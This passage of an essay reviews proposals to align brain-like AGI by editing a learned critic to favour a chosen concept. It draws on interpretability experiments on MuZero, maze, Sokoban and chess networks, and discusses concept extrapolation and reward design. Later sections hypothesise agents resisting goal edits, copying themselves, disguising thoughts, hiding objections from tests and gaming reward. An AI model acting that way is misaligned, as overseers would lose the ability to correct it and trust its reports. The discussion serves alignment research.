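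Further training would fix this fairly quickly, because MuZero trains its policy to match the search's visit counts. In the example, this would raise the policy's probability for "right" from 1% towards 47%. MuZero also adds random noise to the policy's suggestions during training, which helps the search find neglected moves. An agent that has stopped training gets neither the policy updates nor the noise.

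TD-MPC2 depends less on its policy. It draws several hundred short sequences of actions, a few from the policy and the rest at random, keeps the best, and draws new ones close to them. Some of the random sequences would go through the right door even if the policy never suggested it. But TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead and uses the critic to estimate the value of what comes after. Suppose the workshop is ten moves to the left and the storeroom ten moves to the right. The owners have changed the workshop's value, but the critic's estimates for every spot on the way there are still the old ones. The robot would go left until it was within three steps of the workshop, and might then wait outside the door until the critic had relearned the values along the corridor.

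| Agent | What chooses the next move | When the edit can first change behaviour | What may still serve the old goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | The actor | After the actor practises again | The actor and the predicted rewards |
| MuZero | A search that the policy guides | On the next move, if the search tries the better option often enough | The policy's suggestions and the predicted rewards |
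| TD-MPC2 | The best of many short action sequences | On the next move, if the edited state is a few steps away | The predicted rewards and the critic's values for places on the way |

In Byrnes's brain-like agent, as in MuZero, a critic would evaluate what the actor suggests. Byrnes would also lower the value of everything except the chosen concept, so the thought of plugging in would no longer attract the robot. But its actor would still suggest the workshop first.

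### Giving a learned world model a new reward

When the goal changes, the world model should need the least correction, and researchers have used one model for many goals. In 2020, an agent called Plan2Explore first explored simulated environments without a task, looking for situations that were hard for its model to predict. The researchers then supplied a reward, and the agent learned the task by practising inside its model. It did nearly as well as an agent that had received rewards from the start. GenRL, a later agent that takes its goals in words, did something similar.

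These results are encouraging for Byrnes and Herd, though simulated robots are indirect evidence about AGI. The results also don't test the difficulty in the two-room example, because Plan2Explore trained a separate actor for each task and so had no old habits to overcome. It had also explored to learn about its environment in general, whereas an agent that has spent years running a company would mostly know about running a company.

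Whether planning follows a changed goal also depends on what the model learned to predict. Dreamer's world model learns to reconstruct what the agent sees. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and its own policy's choices, and is not trained to predict the next image. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right total reward for every plan or policy in some set, whatever else it leaves out. He et al. point out that this is attractive because a model that has to predict whole images uses much of its capacity on details irrelevant to the task.

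Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers, and it can reach the loading bay by either of two equally long aisles. People often work in one aisle and never in the other. If they always step out of the way, both routes earn the same reward, so a value-equivalent model can treat the two aisles as one. Such a model may not represent where people are. Without that information, owners who later want the robot to avoid disturbing people would have no concept to attach a value to, and more practice inside the model wouldn't help.

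Herd's preference for agents that learn by prediction seems sensible here, because representing the people in the aisle helps an agent predict what it will see and hear, even before anyone gives it a goal that involves them.

### What MuZero's model can't evaluate

He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model predicts the results of plans that the agent wouldn't normally choose. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions they compared the true return

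v = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁

with the return v̂ that the model predicted for the same actions. The error is |v − v̂|.

For the agents' own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short action sequences and grew with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps the models had trained on. He and colleagues then ranked action sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences.

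They also saved each agent at many points in training and used the early models to evaluate the agent's later, better behaviour. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors. This limits planning, since searching harder doesn't help if the model doesn't assign high value to good plans. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the sequences there were too short to show the difference.

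In the last experiment, the agents searched without their policy's guidance, so every move started with the same probability. He et al. also replaced the critic's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. In Cart Pole, the search partly worked, but much worse than with a perfect model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. The learned policy had been limiting the search to plans whose outcomes the model could predict.

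If designers change an agent's goal but keep the old policy's suggestions, the search mostly considers plans that served the old goal. If they remove the suggestions, the search considers plans whose results the model predicts unreliably, and a planner that picks the highest score will often pick a plan because the model is wrong about it. The solution is probably for the agent to adapt gradually, trying slightly unfamiliar plans, correcting its model, and then trying others. That takes real experience as well as imagined practice, and the agent's mistakes would affect people in the meantime.

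He et al. never changed the reward, so their experiments show only how the model handles new behaviour under the old goal. A new goal usually calls for new behaviour, though some would call for less than others. He et al. tested only MuZero, on three small games with no randomness. They suggest that models trained to predict observations might generalise better when data are scarce, and Byrnes's agent would have a model of that kind. Vakalis's results are a reason for caution, since LeWorldModel learned from video without reward and still wrongly predicted how actions would change a robot's speed.

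### A maze network and its cheese

An end-to-end trained network may have no critic to edit, so its designers would have to change activations inside the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes that always had cheese in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

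Halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven that were most active where the cheese was. They then set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these eleven channels, to a large positive number. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

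To measure the effect, they used the direct path from the start to each square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the right moves:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this per-step probability averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited. These figures aren't success rates. If each step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow the path exactly only 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

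The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square drew the mouse there more strongly than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network, which Mini and colleagues hadn't found, must also track cheese. They also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it again didn't make the mouse more likely to go. The equivalent change for the corner worked only when they added it.

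Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as retargetable, but the edit seems to change where the network locates the cheese more than it changes the goal itself. Subtracting the cheese's effect usually had the same result as hiding the cheese. This is like persuading the moon lover that the moon is in a different part of the sky. Wentworth's plan would require designers to replace cheese with something else entirely, and also to deal with the mouse's tendency to go to the corner. A formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would choose the cheese or the corner, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. So this small network has at least two goals that take over in different circumstances, and no single goal that the others serve.

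### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Mini and colleagues didn't show that the maze network plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

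The network has no built-in world model to plan with. It has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier found that networks of this type play better with extra time to compute, which suggests planning but could have other causes.

Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted both concepts far better than probes on the raw board. Each probe used the activations at only one square and had 160 parameters, so it is very unlikely to have computed the plan itself.

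Combined across the board, the readings show connected paths from boxes to targets. They also show the plan developing, as the network extends several paths at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, it starts with a short route and replaces it with a longer one because the short one is blocked. Bush and colleagues then changed the activations that represent the plan, and report that they could steer the network into forming and following plans they chose.

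Shah doubted that a trained network would develop a search that can take new goals. This network does seem to search, but it trained only on getting boxes onto targets. The backward half of its search is especially relevant to retargeting, because a planner that works backward from a goal might produce suitable plans for a new goal without first learning new habits. But changing the goal is harder than changing the plan. If someone wanted the boxes in a row along one wall, the network would need to start its backward search from that wall. Its representation of where boxes should go may be tied to the target markings on the board, in which case the designers could move the goal to other squares but couldn't easily replace it with a different one.

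### A chess network that looks ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a larger network, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine uses the network to guide its search, much as AlphaZero does. They switched off the search and examined the network alone, which has 109 million parameters and still plays very strongly. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network didn't.

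In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network uses that later move in choosing the first. They changed the board slightly to spoil the solution, ran the network on both boards, and copied the activations for one square from the spoiled run into the original run. Copying the square where the later move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the most important of the other squares reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55. A probe also predicted the later move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

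They also found part of the mechanism. One attention head, a component that carries information between squares, often carries it from the later move's square back to the first move's. Removing a single number from that head reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

These interventions all break the look-ahead without directing it toward a new goal. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with two about equally good solutions. Disrupting the later move of one solution often made the network more likely to begin the other, as we would expect if it weighs both. Cruz also found weak traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, but couldn't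 rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz's results are less encouraging about redirecting the network. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head matters more in other lines. The look-ahead seems to rely partly on mechanisms for particular ways of winning at chess. A checkmate detector would be of little use to a player trying to keep as many pawns as possible, which is the problem the commenter raised about Stockfish.

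### When the critic is right and the policy is wrong

The network can also look ahead correctly and still choose a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of them the network chose a quiet move instead. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described still worked, but the last layers changed the choice of move, apparently because caution helps in most ordinary games.

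Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. So a fairly crude edit can change a trained network's priorities. However, the goal was still to win at chess, and making a network less cautious is a much smaller change than giving it a new goal.

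Leela also has a critic, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the critic rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's move, so an agent that used it to compare the two moves would nearly always have chosen correctly. Leela's full search uses the critic and, with enough search, solved these puzzles too. But it needed more search when it started from the final layer's suggestions than from the previous layer's. As in the two-door calculation, a policy that gives the best option a low probability delays the search, even when the critic rates that option highly as soon as the search reaches it.

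### How much an explicit value function helps

These experiments are encouraging for Byrnes and Herd's plan to write the new goal into the critic. Mini and colleagues searched a small network by eye and found eleven channels, but still missed part of what they were looking for. The designers of an agent with a critic already know where its values are, and in Leela the critic was a better guide than the policy when the two disagreed.

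The evidence that competent planning would follow a change of goal is much weaker, because an explicit value function improves neither the actor's suggestions nor the world model's predictions. It does make the remaining work easier to organise. The designers can retrain the actor inside the world model, check its new plans, and delay deployment until those plans are sensible. With a network trained as one piece, they would first have to work out which habits served the old goal and where in the network those habits are stored.

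Byrnes's agent might also depend less on old habits than MuZero does. In his coconut example, the person keeps the outcome in mind and looks for a first step that would lead to it. An actor that works this way would start from the new goal, so it could suggest relevant plans immediately. The Sokoban network shows that training can produce a limited form of backward planning. It is unclear whether this would work for a goal as loose as human flourishing, which has no specific end state to work backward from.

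A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* raised a further problem for very capable agents. An AI that makes computer chips would build specialised tools and train other AI systems to help, rather than do everything in its head. If people then changed its goal to human values, it would face much the same problem as people do now, since it's easy to train a system to pursue something measurable, but nobody knows how to train one to pursue human values. The agent might sincerely want to help but still have tools that only make chips.

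None of these studies gave a skilled planner a truly different goal and then measured how well it pursued that goal. Researchers could do this now in simulated worlds by training a model-based agent thoroughly on one goal, editing its critic to favour another, and counting how much practice it needs to match an agent trained on the second goal from the start. If the edited agent needs only a small fraction of the practice, and that fraction keeps shrinking as agents get larger and their world models broader, Byrnes and Herd could reasonably expect a capable agent to adapt quickly. If the fraction stays high, the edit would save little training, because designers would have to retrain most of the agent's planning under the new goal.

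## Whether the goal can be set in time and survive further learning

Designers can't select a concept as an agent's goal until the agent has learned it. If they wait too long, the agent may be able to stop them from setting the goal. After they set it, the agent keeps learning, perhaps for years, so the goal also has to survive changes in what the agent knows and in the world.

### The time available for the edit

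An agent in training already has desires. If its designers have rewarded it for solving engineering problems, it may have strong desires about engineering by the time it understands human flourishing, and the edit would remove those desires. Byrnes compares this to offering someone in the middle of a long campaign against nuclear weapons a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He would refuse the drug because he wants the campaign to succeed.

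An agent could resist having its desires changed by avoiding experiences that would change them, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he never comes to want one. A more capable agent could copy itself elsewhere or disguise its thoughts.

Herd wrote in 2023 that designers would have a safe interval in which to pause training, when the agent understood people, language and the world reasonably well but couldn't yet escape. He expected this because deep networks improve fairly predictably during training, whereas earlier thinking about AI safety often assumed a sudden jump in ability. He added that progress stays predictable at least until a system directs its own learning or improves itself. A brain-like agent would choose what to explore from early on, so this exception matters here.

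Byrnes is more doubtful and only hopes for such an interval, though he doesn't consider the problem unsolvable. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI*, he suggests boxing the agent, which means cutting it off from the internet and other ways to act on the world. He also suggests that training might start passively, with the agent only learning to predict recorded data.

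Passive training should make the agent less willing to resist, since it would have few desires to protect. But it may not teach the concept well enough. Byrnes suspects the agent also needs a robot body to tell the real world from videos. If so, the passive stage, which is the safest, might end before the agent has learned the concept well enough for it to be selected.

The interval could also be short. Suppose an agent understands flourishing on day 100 of training and could resist an edit on day 130. The designers have 30 days to find the concept and rule out similar ones. If training runs ten times faster, they have three days. They can pause training, but only if they know they are inside the interval and their competitors leave them time to do so.

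Another proposal is to make the agent less interested in resisting. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have suggested building risk-averse AIs, which would prefer a modest payment to a gamble on taking over. For example, suppose an agent's satisfaction from x units of resources is 1 − e⁻ˣ. It values a 90% chance of an unlimited amount at 0.9 and a guaranteed 3 units at about 0.95, so it takes the payment. In a 2026 reply to a reader, Byrnes objected that such offers work only while people control what the agent can get, because an agent that can act freely could earn or take resources elsewhere. That objection is weaker while the agent is still confined, which is when the designers would make their edit.

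A successful edit may end the period in which the designers can still change the agent's goal. If they discover a week later that they chose a concept that only resembles the one they intended, the agent will already value that concept above everything else and have a reason to prevent a second edit. Testing each edit on an isolated copy first would be safer, though a copy that suspected a test might hide its objections.

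### A city that delegates to AI advisers

Suppose the edit worked, the chosen concept was "the humans are in control", and the agent now runs a city's water supply. In everything it saw during training, people in control gave the orders, understood the reasons for them, and could reverse them. Then the city's officials start using AI advisers.

| Arrangement | Officials give the orders | Officials understand the reasons | Officials can reverse a decision |
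|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide for themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials sign whatever the adviser recommends | Yes | Seldom | Yes |
| The adviser decides, but officials can overrule it | No | Seldom | Yes |
| Officials vote to make the adviser's decisions final | Only once | Perhaps | No |

The agent has to work out whether people are still in control. If it associates control mainly with giving orders, it will conclude that officials who sign everything unread are still in control. If it associates control mainly with understanding, it might prevent officials from delegating, overruling them to keep them in control. The final vote is even harder because people lose some control whether the agent allows it or blocks it.

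Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, calls this problem model splintering. Someone builds a goal on features that occur together, but later they no longer do. Concept extrapolation means carrying the concept across such a change. Armstrong told Filan in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that some concepts have one obvious successor and others have several. The old idea of temperature, for example, led to both a precise quantity in physics and the study of how hot or cold people feel.

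In a 2011 paper, Peter de Blanc called the most extreme cases "ontological crises." An agent faces one when its goal refers to things in its old model of the world and it adopts a new model in which those things may not exist. The water agent's case is milder because officials and orders still exist, but its goal is also no longer clearly defined given what it now knows.

Armstrong wants an AI to notice the change and generate several interpretations of what its goal could now mean. In his toy example, an AI gets its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them, and pictures of unsmiling people with the word "sad". Later it learns to change the words. Its past rewards fit a goal about faces just as well as a goal about text, so it should consider both.

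The candidates depend on what the AI encounters. In another of his examples, a classifier sees pictures of two digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. A person sees the upper and lower digits as two features, but each curve of each digit would also work as a feature. If the classifier then sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it has a reason to separate the upper digit from the lower. Similarly, the water agent has no reason to separate orders from understanding until it meets officials who sign without reading.

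The agent could then choose among its candidates or try to satisfy them all. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of a plan's scores on each candidate, which heavily penalises a plan that does badly on any one of them. Suppose the adviser drafts every decision and the officials sign. This scores 1 for giving orders and 0.3 for understanding. If the officials instead take the major decisions themselves and leave the minor ones to the adviser, both scores are 0.6. Adding the scores themselves favours the first arrangement, by 1.3 to 1.2. With natural logarithms, the first totals −1.20 and the second −1.02, so the agent prefers the second.

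Armstrong calls this a placeholder for a better method, and it fails when the candidates are opposites. If one candidate allows people to give up their right to overrule the adviser and another never allows it, no compromise satisfies both.

Armstrong has some grounds for hope, since Americans who began with "all men are created equal" eventually gave women the vote, which the men who signed those words hadn't intended. But he also thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear. Extending them would be harder if many Neanderthals were still alive. He thinks people will have to find out by experiment how hard it is to extend human values to a very different world.

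Choosing corrigibility as the target wouldn't avoid the problem. As Armstrong describes it, corrigibility extrapolates from the well-intentioned assistant, an idea people know only from human examples, to an AI far more capable than any human.

### Plans unlike any the agent has judged before

A concept can also fail when the agent thinks of an unusual plan, even if the world hasn't changed. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which fits some of what people mean by helping someone and conflicts with the rest.

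A person who was unsure about a plan would keep thinking about it and noticing how she felt. Byrnes doesn't know what an edited agent would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with new ones that start with no value, and so stop caring about the matter.

He is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect such moments. For example, the agent's estimate of a plan might keep switching between good and bad as it considers different aspects. He is less sure what should happen next. If the program rejects every doubtful plan, the agent may never do anything, and its developers will probably loosen the rule until the agent acts. If the program stops the agent and asks people to decide, they have to understand what the agent was thinking. The designers could instead make the agent want to ask,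 but then it has to extend the concept of asking to new cases too, such as when its supervisor is drunk or dead, or when the way it words a question determines the answer.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" partly means "good". People judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing by consulting their whole sense of right and wrong, so the concept seems to cover every case. An edited agent would have to judge using only the associations it had learned.

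Several readers objected that language models already judge strange cases well. One guessed that after a day's reflection, Byrnes's own moral judgement of possible futures would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. Byrnes answered that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so such cases aren't really new to these models. He also expects that brain-like AGI won't learn by imitating human writing. But he told another reader that he might have been thinking about the question wrongly.

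The language models are evidence that learned concepts apply more widely than one might expect from a loose bundle of associations. But applying a concept correctly to one strange future is easier than keeping it reliable during a search through thousands of strange plans, as in the example of the staged party.

### Means that become ends

The edited goal also has to compete with other things the agent comes to value while pursuing it. In Byrnes's plan, useful steps gain value because they lead to the goal, so the water agent could come to value full reservoirs and quick decisions. Delegation strengthens this tendency because the adviser's recommendations lead to quick results and gain value each time, while consulting the officials causes delays.

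In 2025 Byrnes suggested changing the learning rule so that the chosen desire can't fade and no other desire can become nearly as strong. This limit protects the goal only when the agent gives it enough attention. Suppose the value of human control stays at 10 and nothing else can rise above 2. The thought "reroute the water now" consists entirely of habits valued at 2, so it scores 2. "Hold a hearing first" includes human control with a weight of 0.15, and its other parts are worth nothing, so it scores 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. The agent reroutes the water. If it had thought more about control, raising the weight to 0.3, the hearing would have scored 3 and won.

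The limit might also make the agent less competent. Byrnes thinks the loss may be small, because habits mostly save an agent from working out familiar steps again, and a good planner can do that when it needs to. He also doesn't need the chosen goal to win every time. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* he hopes only that the agent's good feelings about flourishing won't be crushed entirely. That is easier to achieve but less reassuring, since an agent could keep some concern for human control and still override people whenever they slowed it down.

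### The rival plan: a reward function that stays on

In Byrnes's second plan, which he has spent more time on, designers would write a reward function modelled on human social instincts and leave it running throughout the agent's life. The agent would acquire its own desires, and the reward function would keep correcting them. Byrnes points out that people have such instincts and at least a few turn out wise and kind, so this kind of plan could work in principle. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* agrees that AI alignment has much to learn from how the brain's steering system trains the learning system.

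Byrnes focuses on two human drives. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to think that someone else is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant when other people think well of us. People also imagine this approval when they are alone, and he thinks this is how they come to take pride in being honest or kind.

He thinks an agent would need both sympathy and pride in being a good agent. With sympathy alone, a very powerful agent might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because it would care only about how they felt. He hopes that pride would make it respect what people want.

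These rewards depend on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does. If people punish an agent only when they catch it lying, it may just learn to avoid getting caught. A compassionate person, by contrast, feels bad when she thinks about a friend's suffering, even if the friend will never know that she caused it.

Byrnes suggests that the brain might do this with a learned predictor that updates only when innate circuits detect faces, voices or other signs that a person is present. The predictor comes to recognise thoughts about people. At other times it still responds to those thoughts but doesn't learn from the result. A person can therefore think about an absent friend many times without learning that the friend's feelings have no consequences.

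### Too much correction and too little

This account of compassion led Byrnes to see his two plans as points on one scale. In 2025 he distinguished two kinds of learning in a brain-like agent. If someone tells it that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, its beliefs change but its desires don't. If it tries a new activity and finds it rewarding, it gains a new desire. He calls this second kind the sculpting of desires. Designers can't switch off the first kind in a useful agent, but they can limit the second.

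If the reward function corrects every desire, the agent comes to want exactly what the function rewards and learns to exploit any errors in it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and his example is an agent that gets its reward from human feedback and kidnaps people's families to force good ratings. At the other end of the scale, the designers insert a desire and then protect it from all further learning. The agent won't learn to exploit the reward function, but nothing will correct the desire if it applies badly to new situations. This is under-sculpting, and the one-time edit is an extreme case of it.

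An example with invented numbers shows why a compromise is hard to find. An agent values real human control at 10. It values two other arrangements at 0 because it hasn't encountered them yet: one in which people supervise AI advisers sensibly, and one in which people operate a control panel that isn't connected to anything. The reward function doesn't distinguish between the three and gives 8 for each. Each time the agent encounters an arrangement, the value it places on that arrangement moves a tenth of the way towards the reward.

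| Visits to each arrangement | 0 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real human control | 10 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Sensible supervision of advisers | 0 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Fake control panel | 0 | 5.2 | 7.7 |

If the designers stop the learning at once, the agent never accepts the sensible new arrangement, but if they let it continue, the agent accepts the fake one as quickly as the sensible one. Changing the learning rate or stopping halfway doesn't help. The designers need a reward function that can distinguish the two arrangements, for example by responding to the agent's belief that it is fooling people.

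Statisticians often stop training a model before it starts to fit the noise in its data. Byrnes doubts this would work for desires, because the agent may learn the wrong desire first. People get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, so "don't get caught misleading people" may be easier to learn than "don't mislead people".

Phobias show what can happen when correction stops. Someone terrified of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without becoming less afraid, because the fear itself seems to confirm that spiders are frightening. An under-sculpted agent's desires may also be hard to predict, because they could depend on the order of its early experiences or even on the random numbers used to start its training. Byrnes considers this a minor danger compared with concept extrapolation.

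In 2026 he corrected part of this account, having decided that he had overstated the connection between stopping certain updates and kindness. Stopping updates may produce only phobias and caution. A person cares about people she will never meet because her reward depends on how she believes they feel.

### Byrnes's verdict on both plans

In his December 2025 review of the year's work, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes concluded that both plans have severe and possibly unsolvable problems. The one-time edit seems to conflict with continuous learning, changes in the agent's circumstances and the need to extend concepts. It would also produce an agent with motives unlike those of any person or animal, so nobody has seen how such an agent behaves.

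His biggest worry about the rival plan is that human social instincts may work only under human conditions. People think at about the same speed as those around them, live in a society, and seldom have unlimited power over others. An AGI might need similar conditions for as long as it runs, and he doubts that anyone could provide them. He called both plans a "hacky mess" and had no better plan to offer.

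In 2026 he was still working on social instincts, but said he was much more pessimistic about directly editing desires. His favourite idea was an agent that loves working out the truth and tells people what it finds even when they don't want to hear it. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and explain the options. He thought an innate dislike of confusion might grow into pride in being honest, as he believes it did in him. He expected this plan to fail as well, but liked the others even less.

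Much of his 2026 work considers whether motives such as honesty would survive an extreme imbalance of power. On the pessimistic side, he suspects that people are honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, which a superintelligence wouldn't have to worry about. On the optimistic side, he argues that people also care how they would look to someone who will never see them, such as a cartoon character. He concludes that some motives of this kind could survive, but only if the designers set them up correctly.

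The rival plan also depends on finding learned concepts. To reward an agent for sympathy, the designers have to know when it believes that someone is happy or in pain, and Byrnes leans towards using interpretability to find out. Lookalikes would again be a problem, and the agent might care about teddy bears or fail to care about some people. The plan's one clear advantage over a single edit is that the reward can still correct the agent when its circumstances change, but this helps only if the detectors behind the reward stay accurate for the agent's whole life.

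### Would the agent protect its own goal?

Supporters of a one-time edit can answer that the agent itself will keep its goal from decaying. Alex Turner made a similar argument in 2022 about an AI trained to value diamonds. He argued that once the AI could think about its own learning, it would see that some experiences could weaken its interest in diamonds and so lead to fewer diamonds. It would therefore avoid those experiences or change how it learned from them.

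Turner's argument convinced Herd that an agent would keep a single, well-defined goal that dominated all others. Herd doesn't think the argument covers an agent with several goals, or with one goal spread across many parts of a network. He described the edit as producing only a loose initial alignment, and left open whether that alignment would last in an agent that kept learning and could modify itself.

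His exception may cover most brain-like agents. An agent that always wanted human control and clean water in the same proportions could protect those proportions. But in Byrnes's model, the value of a thought depends on what the agent is attending to. If it is thinking mainly about a broken pipe one day, it may approve a change to itself that it would have rejected the day before. An agent with thousands of useful habits that have values of their own would have many opportunities to approve such changes.

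Byrnes thinks agents have a strong tendency to protect their goals, but with exceptions. Teenagers sometimes tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many older people are glad that their values have changed. He grants that these older people may be rationalising something they couldn't prevent. Still, their example shows that an intelligent being with long-term plans can welcome some changes to its desires.

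Even an agent that protects its desires perfectly can't stop their meaning from changing. The water agent may keep the value of human control at exactly 10 while its concept of control shifts as it learns about advisers. It could store an old copy of the concept and judge everything by that, but the copy would be no use for judging arrangements that didn't exist when the agent stored it.

Gradual change is especially hard to prevent. Suppose each new power the officials give the adviser takes away 5% of the real control they have left. One such step looks harmless, but after ten they have about 60% of their original control, and after fifty about 8%. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that an agent should predict where a whole series of changes to itself would lead before accepting the first. An agent that did this for the city could warn the officials early, but it would still need a current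 concept of control good enough to recognise the final state as a loss.

Goal protection would also preserve a similar but wrong concept that the designers had chosen by mistake. Byrnes describes a broader dilemma about fixing an agent's values. Nobody can predict what an AGI will eventually want unless some of its values are fixed, such as that torture is bad. But fixing those values prevents the AGI from growing morally in those respects and may leave it coping badly with a very different world.

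### Testing agents that keep learning

Researchers could study both the timing and the decay in a simulated town. To measure the timing, they would save copies of model-based agents at many points in training and run two tests on each copy. The first would check whether a probe can find the agent's concept of the residents being in control, including in scenes with fake control panels. The second would let the agent learn that entering a certain room leads to an edit of its critic, then check whether it chooses to go in. The gap between the first copy with a usable concept and the first copy that avoids the room would roughly measure the safe interval. Herd's expectation would look stronger if the gap stayed wide as agents grew larger and if researchers could use small early runs to predict when it would occur in later ones.

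To measure the decay, the researchers would compare three groups of agents. They would edit the first group once and protect the new value. They would reward the second group throughout for visible obedience, and the third based on what the agents believed about the residents' wishes. All three groups would then keep learning while the town introduced advisers and gave them a few more powers at a time. People who hadn't designed the agents would judge beforehand which arrangements left the residents in control.

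If the edited agents rejected sensible delegation or failed to notice that control was disappearing, the researchers could check whether the value had changed, the concept had changed, or some habit had outweighed both. The agents with constant correction should adapt better, but might learn to prefer fake panels. Small agents in a toy town would provide only indirect evidence about a brain-like AGI, but they could show whether rewarding an agent for its beliefs lets it accept sensible delegation without accepting the fake panel. The rival plan depends on this, and Byrnes has so far been able to argue for it only from human examples.
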